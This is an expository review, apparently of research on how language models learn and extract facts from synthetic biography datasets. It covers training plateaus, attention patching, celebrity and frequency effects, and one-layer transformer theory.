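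The wrong options made such patterns useful for choosing an answer. A Llama model had picked them from the answers to other questions, and "Western and Eastern" appeared among the options for nearly a third of all questions. For the question of who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, the options were "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". A reader can answer this without knowing about the phenomenon, because only one option is a person's name. In more than a quarter of the questions that the tested model newly got right, it had previously chosen "Western and Eastern".

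Other questions were unfairly hard, such as one with "shared suffering" as the right answer and "shared suffering and humanity" as a wrong one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also report many duplicate questions and suspect that documents about different events overlap more than they intended. They compared the names and words in the training and test material but found no unusual overlap that would explain the improvement. They have since released another set of questions with wrong options written by a newer model, but their experiments use the old set.

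Their description of the dataset has also become more cautious. The abstract on the ICLR website, under the title *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition*, calls the data effective for "teasing apart different forms of memorization". The revised paper calls it useful for studying them, which fits the results better.

Correct guesses are hardly a problem with bioS, where a model that has learned only what typical answers look like would name the right employer about 0.4% of the time. With model-written documents, researchers cannot calculate the equivalent figure, so they have to measure it by leaving some events out of training altogether and asking the model about those as well.

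### SynWikiBio

Pham and colleagues used GPT-4o much less in SynWikiBio, the dataset for their experiments on contradictory facts. GPT-4o supplied the names of 2,000 people, but the text comes from five fixed templates. Each template covers a whole biography, always with the facts in the same order.

The birthplaces, universities and companies are strings of random letters. Niels Cavalli, for example, was born in "Actm, Etpofnm" and went to the "University of Ukopnwm". Random strings matter because the experiments start from pretrained models, which might already have learned facts about real universities. The researchers removed any names and strings that appeared in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. They could not do this for the other three models, whose training data are not public.

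Each random string also starts with a different token, so the researchers can use a single token to track which university the model ranks highest at each layer. With ordinary names, many of the options would begin with the same word. The drawback is that there are only 25 universities, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time, compared with 0.3% in bioS.

Half of the people have a second biography that contradicts the first, which brings the total to 3,000 biographies. Pham and colleagues define the two versions as identical except for one fact. But in their example, Cavalli's university changes to "Ohfgrgr" and his major from Economics to Finance, apparently because the generator treats university and major as a pair. The major can't reveal the answer because the test prompt stops before it, but the model has still trained on two contradictions instead of one.

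The same prompt repeats Cavalli's birth date and birthplace before asking for his university. The model could use those details to answer correctly, as it could in bioS single, so a correct answer does not show that it can recall the university from his name alone.

### Which corpus suits which question

| Corpus | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| bioS | Whether order, wording or repeated names make facts extractable | Whether the effect holds in less regular text |
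| 2025 templates | When a model begins to learn about individuals, and how fast | Whether it could answer questions at each stage |
| bioR | Whether a result from templates survives freer writing | Which feature of the writing caused a difference |
| FictionalQA | How learning from web-like documents differs from memorizing them word for word | How much of the improvement comes from specific facts |
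| SynWikiBio | Which parts of a model favor one of two contradictory facts | Whether the model can recall either fact from the name alone |

Researchers learn more from running the same experiment on both template and model-written biographies than on either alone. If both give the same result, as they did for the failure on single biographies, neither the rigid templates nor the details Llama made up can fully explain it. If the results differ, researchers can add features of the freer text to the templates one at a time, such as job titles that hint at the employer, to find which one causes the difference.

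## The plateau before facts are learned

The studies described so far mostly tested models at the end of training. Zucchet and colleagues used their redesigned templates to measure knowledge during training as well. They found that a model first learns which values are common, then goes through a long plateau in which it seems to learn nothing about individual people, and finally starts to learn facts about them.

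Their standard model was a transformer with 8 layers, a hidden state of 512 numbers and 44 million parameters, not counting the embedding layer. Every training sequence was a newly generated biography.

The researchers tracked two measures on the held-back wordings. Attribute loss is the average loss per attribute value. Attribute accuracy counts a value as correct only if the model predicts every token of it, so a model that misses the first token of "Erasmus University, Rotterdam" but predicts the rest gets no credit. The researchers relied mostly on the loss, which changes more smoothly.

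### The score of a model that knows nobody

A model that has learned the 800 possible cities but nothing about James Frida Zhu can do no better than give each city a probability of 1/800. Its loss on "Shanghai" is then ln 800, or about 6.7 nats. A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

The same calculation for each attribute gives the no-knowledge baseline:

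| Attribute | Possible values | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.68 |
| Current location | 800 | 6.68 |
| University | 200 | 5.30 |
| Major | 100 | 4.61 |
| Company | 500 | 6.21 |
| Birth date | 200 × 12 × 31 = 74,400 | 11.22 |
| **Average** | | **6.78** |

The loss of 6.78 nats equals the 9.8 bits calculated earlier and corresponds to choosing among about 880 equally likely options. At this loss, attribute accuracy would be about 0.3%, nearly all of it from lucky guesses about majors, universities and companies.

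An average loss below 6.78 doesn't show how knowledge is distributed. The model may have learned a little about everyone or a lot about a few people.

### The three phases

Training followed the same course in all five runs of the main experiment:

1. **Value statistics.** In a very short first phase, the attribute loss falls to the no-knowledge baseline. The model now predicts a city after "is a native of" and a subject after "holds a degree in", with roughly the right frequencies.
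2. **Plateau.** The loss stays at the baseline and accuracy stays near zero, for thousands of steps if the population is large.
3. **Individual facts.** The loss falls below the baseline and accuracy rises as the model gradually links people to their attributes.

The plateau gets longer as the population grows. For N people, the step at which it ended closely followed

plateau end ≈ 0.43 × N^0.81.

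This gives a plateau of about 750 steps for 10,000 people and 4,800 steps for 100,000. In the larger population, each person comes up a tenth as often but the plateau is only about 6.5 times as long, so the model has trained on each person about 35% fewer times by the end of the plateau.

### Too little evidence or too little slope

Zucchet and colleagues give two possible explanations for the plateau. The statistical one is that a single biography is not enough to show that a fact belongs to a person. When a model first trains on "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", Shanghai could be a random draw from the 800 cities. Only further biographies of Zhu show that the birthplace stays the same, and in a larger population Zhu takes longer to come up again.

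The optimization explanation is that the model gets stuck near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat even though lower values exist further away. Training adjusts the parameters by following the slope of the loss, so progress through a flat region is slow even when the data contain all the necessary information.

The plateau's length grows nearly in proportion to the number of people, which the researchers take as support for the statistical explanation. I think this is weak support, because the optimization explanation also predicts a longer plateau for more people. With more people, each person makes up a smaller share of the training text, so the parameters that could store that person's facts change more slowly.

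The data also contain enough evidence for the general rule, that facts belong to people, long before the model learns it. If biographies are drawn at random from 100,000 people, the first repeated person appears after about √(π × 100,000 / 2) ≈ 400 draws on average. That person's two biographies agree on all six attributes, which would almost never happen by chance. A perfect learner could infer the rule from this one pair and would then need only one biography of each person. The model's plateau lasts 4,800 steps, each with a whole batch of biographies, so a lack of evidence for the rule cannot explain it.

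### Borrowing attention from another model

A better test is to give a model the attention patterns, meaning the weights on earlier tokens, that it would otherwise have to learn. Zucchet and colleagues ran the test, which they call attention patching, as follows:

1. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it at several points between step 0 and step 16,000.
2. They started training a second model from the same initial parameters.
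3. For each training text, they also ran one of the saved copies on that text. At every layer, they replaced the second model's attention pattern with the one from the saved copy.
4. They trained the rest of the second model as usual and left the saved copy unchanged.

The borrowed patterns determined only where the second model took information from. The model still had to learn what information to take and how to use it, through its own token vectors and feed-forward layers, for example.

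The second model had no plateau when it used the reference model's attention patterns from after the plateau. Patterns from later copies of the reference model generally let the second model learn faster, and most of this improvement came from copies saved during the plateau. The reference model's attention was therefore improving while its loss stayed flat.

Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception, slowing learning even more than patterns from an untrained model. By then, the reference model had learned to predict typical values, which requires only the words that identify the attribute, such as "native of". It therefore gave those words much of its attention and the name very little. An untrained model spreads its attention roughly evenly, so the name gets some.

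The researchers also let the second model use its own attention for a while before switching to the borrowed patterns. They varied the time of the switch and the age of the saved copy separately, and reached the same conclusions.

These results favor the optimization explanation, since the second model learned from the same kind of data without a plateau. They do not completely rule out the statistical explanation, which holds that the model needs repeated biographies to discover that facts depend on the person. Attention that favors names already reflects this rule. The late copies had also learned many individual facts and calculated a new pattern for each text, so their patterns could in principle have carried traces of those facts to the second model.

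### How errors reach the name

Zucchet and colleagues explain the effect of attention by following the errors backwards through the model. In "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", the model predicts "Shanghai" at the word "of". To recall the fact, it has to look up the birthplace at "Zhu" and use attention to bring it to "of".

When the prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts each parameter according to how much it contributed to the error. The correction travels back along the attention links that carried information forward, in proportion to their weights. If "of" gives little attention to "Zhu", most of the correction goes to positions such as "native", where changing the parameters does little to store a fact about Zhu. The layers that should store it at "Zhu" hardly change. Shifting attention toward "Zhu" also does little to reduce the error while there is nothing useful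 to retrieve from it. Researchers call this kind of difficulty a credit assignment problem.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a similar problem in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each with d numbers, and the correct output is a fixed matrix times the last vector. The model has to learn the matrix and learn to attend only to the last vector.

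Let α be the share of attention on the last vector, which starts at 1/T, and let w measure how much of the correct matrix the model has learned, which starts at zero. At the beginning of training,

rate of change of w = α / √d = 1 / (T√d),

while the attention does not change at all. It gets no training signal until w is above zero, and w grows slowly because so little attention is on the right vector. As w grows, attention starts to shift towards that vector, which makes w grow faster. The two speed each other up until the loss drops suddenly. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the length of the plateau is proportional to T√d, and simulations matched this closely.

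The equation also suggests why borrowed attention removes the plateau. If all the attention is on the last vector from the start, α is 1 instead of 1/T, so w initially grows T times as fast. That is 512 times as fast for a sequence of 512 vectors, a length the researchers simulated.

This theory complicates the biography study's account, in which the model seems to store facts only after attention develops. In the simple model, the matrix starts learning first, and this produces the signal that attention learns from. Perhaps a language model also has to store a little about some people before its attention can shift towards names.

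The theory predicts exact plateau lengths less reliably. When the researchers trained a standard two-layer transformer on a more realistic version of the task, the plateau grew as T^0.80 × d^1.29, rather than T × d^0.5. They found that the exponents depend on the architecture, the details of the task and the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. The theory therefore cannot predict the exponent of 0.81 for biographies. Its task also includes no people or facts.

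### Which part of recall develops late

In the biography study, the researchers also measured the model's attention during training. At the position where the model predicts the first token of a value, attention to the person's name was low in the first phase and rose throughout the plateau. This attention carries the attribute from the name to the prediction.

An earlier part of recall developed much sooner. Within a few hundred training steps, the last token of a name already attended strongly to the other name tokens in the first layer, which lets the model combine them into a full name. The researchers suspect this happened early because the name helps a model predict which template comes next in their data. This is plausible because each person had their own set of 20 training templates.

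The researchers acknowledge that these measurements are only correlational. Attention to a position has no effect if the model takes no information from it, and the analysis uses a simplified picture of recall that omits how the model passes along the attribute type. Attention patching provides stronger evidence because it changes the attention and measures the effect on learning.

### Other settings and a model without attention

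The three phases also appeared when the researchers changed the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of people, which ranged from 4,000 to 128,000. The largest model had 400 million parameters. Outside the main experiment, they ran each setting with only one random seed, citing how little the five main runs differed. Small differences between settings are therefore more likely to be due to chance than the overall pattern is.

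One of these tests replaced the attention-based model with Hawk, a recurrent model that reads tokens in order and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. Hawk also went through a plateau, even though it had no attention patterns to learn.

The slow development of attention therefore can't cause every such plateau. A broader version of the explanation could still hold, because a recurrent model also has to learn to carry information about the person from the name to the value, and its errors have to travel back along the same route. But attention patching can't be used on a model without attention, so the evidence for the mechanism covers only transformers.

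### Later studies of the phases

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, found the same kind of plateau with a different set of templates. They trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The plateau appeared in all three versions of the data, in which each person had one entry, five entries, or a random number averaging five.

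A model could leave the plateau without learning facts it could use in other wordings. With one entry per person, the model eventually predicted the first token of 95.8% of attributes in the training texts, but only 15.4% in newly worded texts. With five entries per person, it reached 94.7% in the newly worded texts.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to how often words occur. They used 100 templates per attribute, so a given template appears in about one entry in 100, while a given person appears in about one in 100,000. Training therefore provides about 1,000 times as many examples linking a template to its typical values as linking a full name to its own. In their simplified one-layer model, a token also receives more attention as its links to values grow stronger, so templates gain attention before names do. This would help explain why the patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 helped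 so little in the patching experiment.

To test their explanation, they compared the answers of a model on the plateau with those of the fully trained model. For a given template, the plateau model's answers varied less from person to person, so it was relying mostly on the template. But this is expected of any model that knows almost nothing about individuals, and it doesn't show that word frequency is the cause of the plateau. Attention patching removed the plateau without changing how often any word occurred, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. It may be one reason attention takes so long to shift to names.

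Models learn in the same order when the data are artificial symbols instead of English biographies. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) used such symbols for 256 subjects with eight types of attribute. They put 80 filler symbols between each subject and its attribute, and the statistics of the filler depended on the attribute type. A two-layer transformer first learned to predict an attribute of the right type, and only later the right attribute for the subject.

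Attention also seems to limit learning on tasks that involve no stored facts. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. During the plateau, the models often found a partial solution, but their outputs were repetitive and their hidden states for different tokens were nearly parallel. The slow learning of attention was a major bottleneck, and changing the attention directly greatly changed the length of the plateau. This independently supports the idea behind attention patching. Gopalani and Hu also found the repetition and nearly parallel hidden states early in the pretraining of two language models, Pythia and OLMo.

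Recall seems to develop in a less orderly way in models trained on ordinary text. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) examined saved copies of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from different stages of pretraining. The model learned facts about locations faster and more stably than facts whose answers were names. General-purpose attention heads dominated early, and more specialized ones developed later. Even late in training, many inactive heads became active again and took on specialized roles.

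*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports that when pretrained models continue training on new facts, the proportions of the different kinds of attention head involved in recall become stable in a later phase. Pretraining has already shaped attention in these models, whereas the biography models start from random parameters and have to develop theirs.

The OLMo results suggest that a large model may not have one plateau that ends for all facts at once. Some kinds of facts appear far more often than others in ordinary text, so the model could already be recalling birthplaces while it is still learning to retrieve other attributes. An average over all facts would hide these separate plateaus.

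## When some people appear far more often than others

Most of the experiments so far gave every invented person the same amount of text. Real text is less even. There are many accounts of Abraham Lincoln's life and perhaps one of a local councillor's. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether having plenty of text about some people helps a model answer questions about others, and found a very large effect.

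### The celebrity experiment

The researchers called their original 100,000 people the minority and added 100,000 "celebrities" with different names. Each minority person had one biography entry and each celebrity had five. In bioS, each celebrity's five entries differed in wording and sentence order, while each minority entry had its sentences in a random order. In bioR, Llama wrote the entries for both groups.

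The model trained on everyone's biographies, then on questions about the celebrities only. The test used questions about the minority:

| Text for the minority | Accuracy without celebrities | Accuracy with celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| bioS single+permute1 | 4.4% | 86.8% |
| bioR single | 10.0% | 76.3% |

The minority's own texts were the same in both columns. If the training budget was also the same, the model trained on those texts less often when celebrities were present. The two groups have 600,000 bioS entries between them, so 80,000 training steps cover each entry about 90 times, compared with 540 times for the minority alone. (The paper puts the celebrities' share of the training text at one sixth, but five entries against one would give them five sixths. Even with one sixth, the minority would lose some exposure.)

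The fine-tuning questions were also different, but the improvement came from pretraining. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead fine-tuned on questions about half of the minority and tested on the other half, the results hardly changed. The choice of questions could have mattered because the celebrities' facts were well stored, and *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* later found that models answer better after fine-tuning on well-stored facts.

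### Which added text helps

Adding just any text does not work, as the earlier test with Wikipedia articles and books showed.

Celebrities also helped less when their biographies were formatted differently from the minority's. In one test, the minority's sentences kept the fixed order of bioS single while the celebrities' were shuffled. Accuracy still rose, but by less than in the main experiment. This is probably because a fixed order lets the model predict later facts from earlier ones in the same way for the whole minority, so it can rely less on their names.

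In another test, the minority's entries repeated the full name in every sentence and the celebrities' did not. The gain was again smaller, but this is weaker evidence because repeating names already helps a model extract facts. Accuracy therefore probably started higher and had less room to rise.

Probes of the hidden states showed that adding celebrities changed how the model stored the minority's facts. P-probing could recover the minority's attributes earlier in the biographies, and Q-probing could recover more of them from the name alone. The model could still have reproduced each minority entry by predicting later facts from earlier ones. But the celebrities' facts came in varying orders, so only the name was a reliable clue to them. The model seems to have learned to look up celebrities by name and then used the same method for everyone else.

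### Varying only how often people appear

In the 2023 experiment, the celebrities appeared more often than the minority and in more varied text, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of frequency and variety. Zucchet and colleagues varied only frequency, because their model trained on newly generated biographies of all people, whether they appeared often or rarely.

They ranked N people and drew the person at rank i with probability

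p(i) = i^(−a) / (1^(−a) + 2^(−a) + … + N^(−a)).

With a = 0, everyone is equally likely to be sampled. Larger values of a make the people at the top of the list more likely to be sampled, and a = 1 gives Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies in ordinary text. For 100,000 people and a = 0.7, the first person appears in about 1% of all biographies, and the first 10,000 people account for almost half. About 81% of the population appears less often than under uniform sampling.

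The researchers tried values of a from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with populations from 4,000 to 256,000. In runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest for a between 0.6 and 0.8 for every population size. Higher values lengthened the plateau, probably because the model overfitted to a few very common people. A simpler scheme, which drew one group of "celebrities" 2 to 16 times as often as everyone else, had similar benefits.

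### Why common people help the model learn about rare ones

The plateau ends when the model has learned to direct attention to names. It can learn this from the biographies of a small group of people, and the same attention pattern then works for the rest of the population.

The simplified attention model from the previous section shows how this could happen. That model has to learn a matrix and also learn to attend to the last of T vectors, each with d numbers. Zucchet and colleagues changed the task so that, with probability p, the last vector was always the same one. The model learns the correct output for this repeated vector first, which gives it a reason to attend to the last position. The extra attention then speeds up learning for all the other vectors. The length of the plateau becomes proportional to

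T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

For d = 64 and p = 0.2, the denominator is about 1.8, so the plateau is about 1.8 times shorter. The plateau shortens even when the test data never contain the repeated vector.

Small transformers showed a similar benefit on a task that required finding a matching item earlier in the input. When two items were the one to match more often than the others, the models learned the task in roughly half the time, as measured on data without this repetition. With too much repetition, the models learned strategies that did not generalize. The theory also predicts that the advantage is temporary, because the model eventually learns the less common cases more slowly than it would from balanced data.

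### The cost after the plateau

After the plateau ends, the model learns faster about people who appear more often. Everyone counts equally in the final score, so slow learning about the rarest people keeps the score down. Uniform sampling therefore makes this phase fastest, but it also lengthens the plateau.

A small calculation shows how the two effects compete. Take 100,000 people and 128 biographies per training step, as in the 2025 experiments. With uniform sampling, the formula in the previous section gives a plateau of about 4,800 steps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a = 0.7 cuts this to 2,400. The table gives the average number of biographies of a person that the model trains on after the plateau:

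| Person's rank | 6,000 steps, uniform | 6,000 steps, a = 0.7 | 16,000 steps, uniform | 16,000 steps, a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 14.3 | 26.9 |
| 50,000 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 14.3 | 8.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 5.4 |

In the short run, uniform sampling keeps the model on the plateau for most of training. The skewed distribution gives the person in the middle of the list more useful exposure, and the last person loses very little. In the long run, the shorter plateau matters less, and more than half of the population would be better off with uniform sampling.

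The experiments followed this pattern. The value of a that gave the lowest final attribute loss was higher for larger populations and for shorter training.

### Starting with a subset

Changing the distribution during training avoids much of this compromise. Zucchet and colleagues tested a warm-up schedule that first trained the model on a subset of the people, then on the whole population, sampling uniformly in both stages. The small subset shortens the plateau, and the uniform second stage lets the model learn quickly about everyone.

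The warm-up schedule stored more knowledge than the best of the power-law distributions. Its advantage was greatest with large populations, when a uniformly trained model had barely begun to learn about individuals by the end of the run. With few people or a long run, the plateau takes up little of the training, so shortening it helps less.

The comparison slightly favors the warm-up schedule because the researchers chose the best result for each method, and they tried 20 combinations of subset size and duration but only six values of a. They ran each combination only once. They tested only two families of fixed distribution, so a better fixed distribution could exist.

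For 128,000 people, the best warm-up settings were at the edge of the range the researchers tried, with a long first stage and a large subset. The model might have done well simply because it trained for so long on fewer people. To check, they trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout. It got 97.72% of their attributes right, which is equivalent to 63.26% for the full population of 128,000, compared with 94.92% for the model with the warm-up.

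The largest warm-up subset tested had 32,000 people, a quarter of the population. Even if the model recalled every attribute of those people, it must have recalled at least 93% of the attributes of the other 96,000 to average 94.92%. So the warm-up helped the model learn about people added to the training data later.

### When the model is too small

Uneven frequencies can also help when a model lacks the capacity to store facts about everyone. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, trained models with 3.4 million to 253 million parameters on biographies of 400,000 people. With uniform sampling, accuracy on most attributes stayed near zero until the models reached a critical size, then rose sharply. They also sampled people according to a power law, and in the main version of this setup the most common person appeared about 1,300 times as often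 as the rarest. Accuracy then rose gradually with model size, and the models learned about the most common people first.

Pan and colleagues' explanation for this is that a model with limited capacity reduces its average error most by storing the facts that appear most often. When everyone appears equally often, storing one person's facts helps no more than storing another's. Measuring accuracy may make the jump look sharper than it is, because a model that stored half of the information about each person would still get most answers wrong.

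This benefit is different from a shorter plateau, and it does not extend to the rarest people. A small model learns less about them because it learns about people who appear more often instead.

Models can fail to memorize even frequently repeated biographies when these are mixed with other text. In one experiment in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, biographies of 320,000 people made up 20% of the training text and the rest was web pages. A 70-million-parameter model had memorized almost none of the biographies after about 3,000 exposures to each person. Randomly removing some of the people, so that the others appeared more often, increased the number of biographies that models memorized under such conditions. Unlike the warm-up schedule, however, this prevents the model from learning about the people removed.

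### How much of the celebrity effect is due to frequency

Zucchet and colleagues say their results partly explain the 2023 experiment. The celebrities appeared more often than the minority, so they could have helped the model learn to use names sooner. That would also benefit the minority, as it did in 2025.

But the 2023 model trained without celebrities memorized the minority's biographies almost perfectly and still could not answer questions about them, so slow learning alone does not explain its failure. Wang, Shang and colleagues saw a similar failure in their model with one entry per person, after the plateau.

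In the 2023 experiments, the model trained repeatedly on a single text about each minority person, whereas in the 2025 design it almost never saw the same biography twice, so memorizing particular texts was of little use. Making some people more common in the 2025 design mainly changed how soon the model learned usable facts, while adding celebrities in 2023 changed whether the facts became usable at all. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the repeated texts may have made the celebrity effect larger in 2023 than in their own experiments.

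The celebrities helped less when the minority's sentences followed a fixed order, even though each celebrity had five entries in every bioS test. Frequency therefore also doesn't explain why the format of the biographies mattered.

Timing could still connect the two results. If celebrities lead the model to use names early in training, it may store the minority's facts by name before it learns to predict them from the surrounding text. An experiment could test this by giving each celebrity a single unchanging entry and repeating it five times as often as a minority entry. If these celebrities helped as much as those with varied biographies, frequency alone would be enough; otherwise, the variety would have to be part of the explanation.

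## Why varied wording helps: small models and proofs

Varied biographies make facts extractable, but even a 12-layer transformer is too complex for anyone to prove why. Several groups have studied simpler versions of the problem, in which every name and answer is a single token and the model often has only one layer. These versions reproduce the plateau and some of the benefit of variety. Allen-Zhu and Li blame the original failure on a shortcut in which the model predicts someone's employer from the earlier facts in the text, and the simpler versions mostly leave this shortcut out.

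### Facts as pairs in a weight matrix

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat a weight matrix as a store of input-output pairs. Each person has a random input vector e, and each answer has a random output vector u. All have d numbers and length 1. Storing a fact means adding the product of its two vectors to the matrix, so N facts give

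W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ.

To recall Forger's birthplace, the model multiplies W by her vector and picks the answer whose output vector best matches the result. Her own pair gives Princeton a score of 1. Every other pair adds a small error, because two random vectors overlap by about 1/√d. Most of these errors multiply two such overlaps, so each is about 1/d, and N of them with random signs add up to about √N/d. With d = 768 and N = 10,000, the typical total error is 100/768 ≈ 0.13, well below 1.

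Recall therefore works until N approaches the number of parameters in the matrix, d², apart from a logarithmic factor. Vectors at right angles to each other would cause no errors, but only 768 of them fit in 768 dimensions, so the matrix could store only 768 pairs.

This result assumes that no two people share an answer. If many do, the capacity of a single matrix can fall to about d. A feed-forward layer keeps more capacity, as long as its width is at least roughly the number of facts that share an answer. In bioS, about 500 people share each birth city, and the feed-forward layers of small GPT-2 are 3,072 units wide.

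Nichani and colleagues then proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts about many subjects and relations. Each prompt contains a subject token and a relation token, such as "capital", among random filler tokens. Attention picks out these two tokens, and either the feed-forward layer or attention itself maps them to the answer. The model can reach 100% accuracy if the number of parameters in either part is proportional to the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors. In experiments, the number of facts models could recall with at least 99% accuracy also grew linearly with model size. This fits the constant number of bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in 2024, but because of the logarithmic factors, the theory can't predict their figure of two bits.

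For a still simpler model, Nichani and colleagues proved that learning happens in stages. When there are many more subjects than relations, the weights for relation tokens grow first, while those for subjects stay close to zero. At this stage, a model asked for the capital of France names a random country's capital. In a simulation with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, the loss started at ln 32 ≈ 3.5, plateaued at ln 8 ≈ 2.1, and then fell to zero. The plateau is at the no-knowledge baseline, as in the biography experiments. It also occurs well outside the range the theorem covers, since the proof requires at least 8 × 4 × √(2 × 8) = 128 subjects in this case.

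The theory explains storage and the plateau, but it cannot explain why a model fails to extract facts from a single repeated text, because it assumes that the filler changes at random in every example. Under that assumption, only the subject and relation reliably predict the answer.

A model also has to learn these stored pairs from a limited number of examples. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for a one-layer model that must find one informative token in a sequence and map it to a label. Longer sequences made the task harder, while more examples or longer vectors made it easier. A model that packs more facts into shorter vectors may therefore need more training data to learn them.

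### When questions about some people unlock the rest

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, study the question test itself. Each of their pretraining sentences has five tokens, including a subject, a phrase such as "was born in" and an answer. Each frequent fact appears with K different phrases from a pool of R synonymous ones, and each rare fact appears with only one. They then fine-tune the model on n questions about frequent facts. Each question consists of a subject and a token that marks the question format.

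In pretraining, a phrase such as "hails from" always follows the subject, so when the model first sees a question, it tends to continue with such a phrase instead of the answer. Each fine-tuning question trains the model to suppress the phrases that followed that subject in pretraining. The same phrases also followed other subjects, so suppressing them helps with questions about other people too. Once the fine-tuning questions have covered the whole pool of phrases, the model can answer questions about people who were not in the fine-tuning data.

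With enough questions, the theorem guarantees that the share of wrong answers on other people is at most

R × exp(−nK² / 2R²).

More wordings per fact help because each question then covers more phrases. A larger pool makes extraction harder because there are more phrases to cover. The table gives the number of questions at which this formula reaches 1%:

| Wordings per fact (K) | Pool of 50 phrases | Pool of 100 phrases |
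|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,600 | 184,200 |
| 2 | 10,600 | 46,100 |
| 5 | 1,700 | 7,400 |

If nK/R is below some constant, many phrases stay uncovered and the model fails on at least a fixed share of questions, even though it has stored the answers.

The bound can be compared with bioS single, which had about 50 templates per attribute, one wording per person, and fine-tuning questions about 50,000 people. For these numbers, the formula gives an error of at most

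50 × exp(−50,000 / 5,000) ≈ 0.2%.

The actual model answered about 98% of university questions incorrectly. The theorem does not strictly apply, because it requires a hidden state far longer than GPT-2's. With the other settings from Xu and Chen's simulations, it would require more than two trillion numbers per token for 100,000 people. Even so, a shortage of covered phrases probably does not explain the 2023 failure.

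The kind of failure is also different. Xu and Chen call theirs a simple form of hallucination, but in their proof the model wrongly continues with a phrase. A hallucination is usually a plausible false answer, like the generic work cities that the biography model seems to have given.

The predicted trends held in Xu and Chen's own five-token experiments, both for the one-layer model and for a 12-layer GPT-2. Accuracy rose with the number of wordings and questions, and fell as the pool of phrases grew. In one test with 30 phrases, accuracy on other people's facts was 38% after fine-tuning on 10 questions, 91% after 20 and 100% after 40. Low-rank fine-tuning gave the same results for all three numbers of questions, although the theorem requires many more questions for it. Xu and Chen believe this requirement is stricter than necessary.

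Accuracy can fall again if fine-tuning goes on too long. The question token then starts to raise the probability of answers from the fine-tuning data, whichever subject the question names. The researchers looked for the best stopping point in their five-token experiments, so a fixed training schedule could give lower accuracy.

#### Checks on PopQA

Xu and Chen also tested their predictions on PopQA, a public set of factual questions. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on films and their directors, with sentences such as "Atlantic was helmed by Ewald André Dupont", then fine-tuned it on questions about some of the films. Accuracy on the other films rose with both the number of wordings per film and the number of questions. These sentences are closer to ordinary language, but each still states a single fact right after the film's name.

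They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, which already had its ordinary pretraining, on questions about capitals:

| Places in the fine-tuning questions | Exact match | F1 (partial credit) |
|---|---|---|
| Many Wikipedia page views | 26.36% | 28.68% |
| Few Wikipedia page views | 20.93% | 22.74% |

The difference of about five points is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence for the theorem. Page views measure how often people read about a place, and the places may have differed both in how often Llama's training text mentioned them and in how many wordings it used. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* offers another explanation for the same result, which is that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts teaches a model to ignore the name in the question.

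#### Changing the route to a fact

Vasudeva and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on some subjects can help a model recall facts about others in a new format. Their test resembled a list such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the model must infer that a country comes next. Their pretrained two-layer model scored close to zero on such lists, although it could recall the facts in their original format. After fine-tuning on lists about half of the subjects, it succeeded on lists about the other half.

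The explanation uses a model with one layer and no feed-forward part. One attention head raises the scores of all attributes of the right type, such as all countries. A second head lowers the score of every attribute that does not belong to the subject. Only the correct answer has its score raised by the first head and not lowered by the second. Fine-tuning changes how the first head identifies the type, but the weights that link subjects to their attributes stay the same.

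This proof requires the fine-tuning data to include every possible attribute value, though not every subject. The biography questions easily meet this condition for cities, because there are 50,000 people and only 200 cities. As in Xu and Chen's account, fine-tuning gives the model a new way to retrieve facts it has already linked to the subject, but it would not create a missing link.

### One hundred facts in ten templates

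*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) varied the pretraining text more directly, using 100 facts, each a pair of tokens, and 10 templates. A template is a rule for generating filler text from three other tokens, with one position reserved for each half of the fact. The model receives the first half of a 50-token sequence, including the fact's first token, and has to complete the rest with the correct second token.

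Diversity is the share of the ten templates in which each fact appears during training. At 0.1, a fact appears in one template, and at 0.9 it appears in nine. The models are not fine-tuned, so instead of asking questions, the test puts each fact into templates where it did not appear during training.

The main model had 4 layers and a hidden state of 32 numbers. It trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences. As in the biography experiments, the variety of wording changed while exposure stayed about the same, at roughly 19,200 sequences per fact.

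By the end of training, the model recalled facts almost perfectly in familiar templates at every diversity level. Recall in new templates depended on how the templates differed:

| What varies between templates | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the fact | Severe failure | Slightly slower learning |
| Filler patterns | Slight delay | Slower learning |
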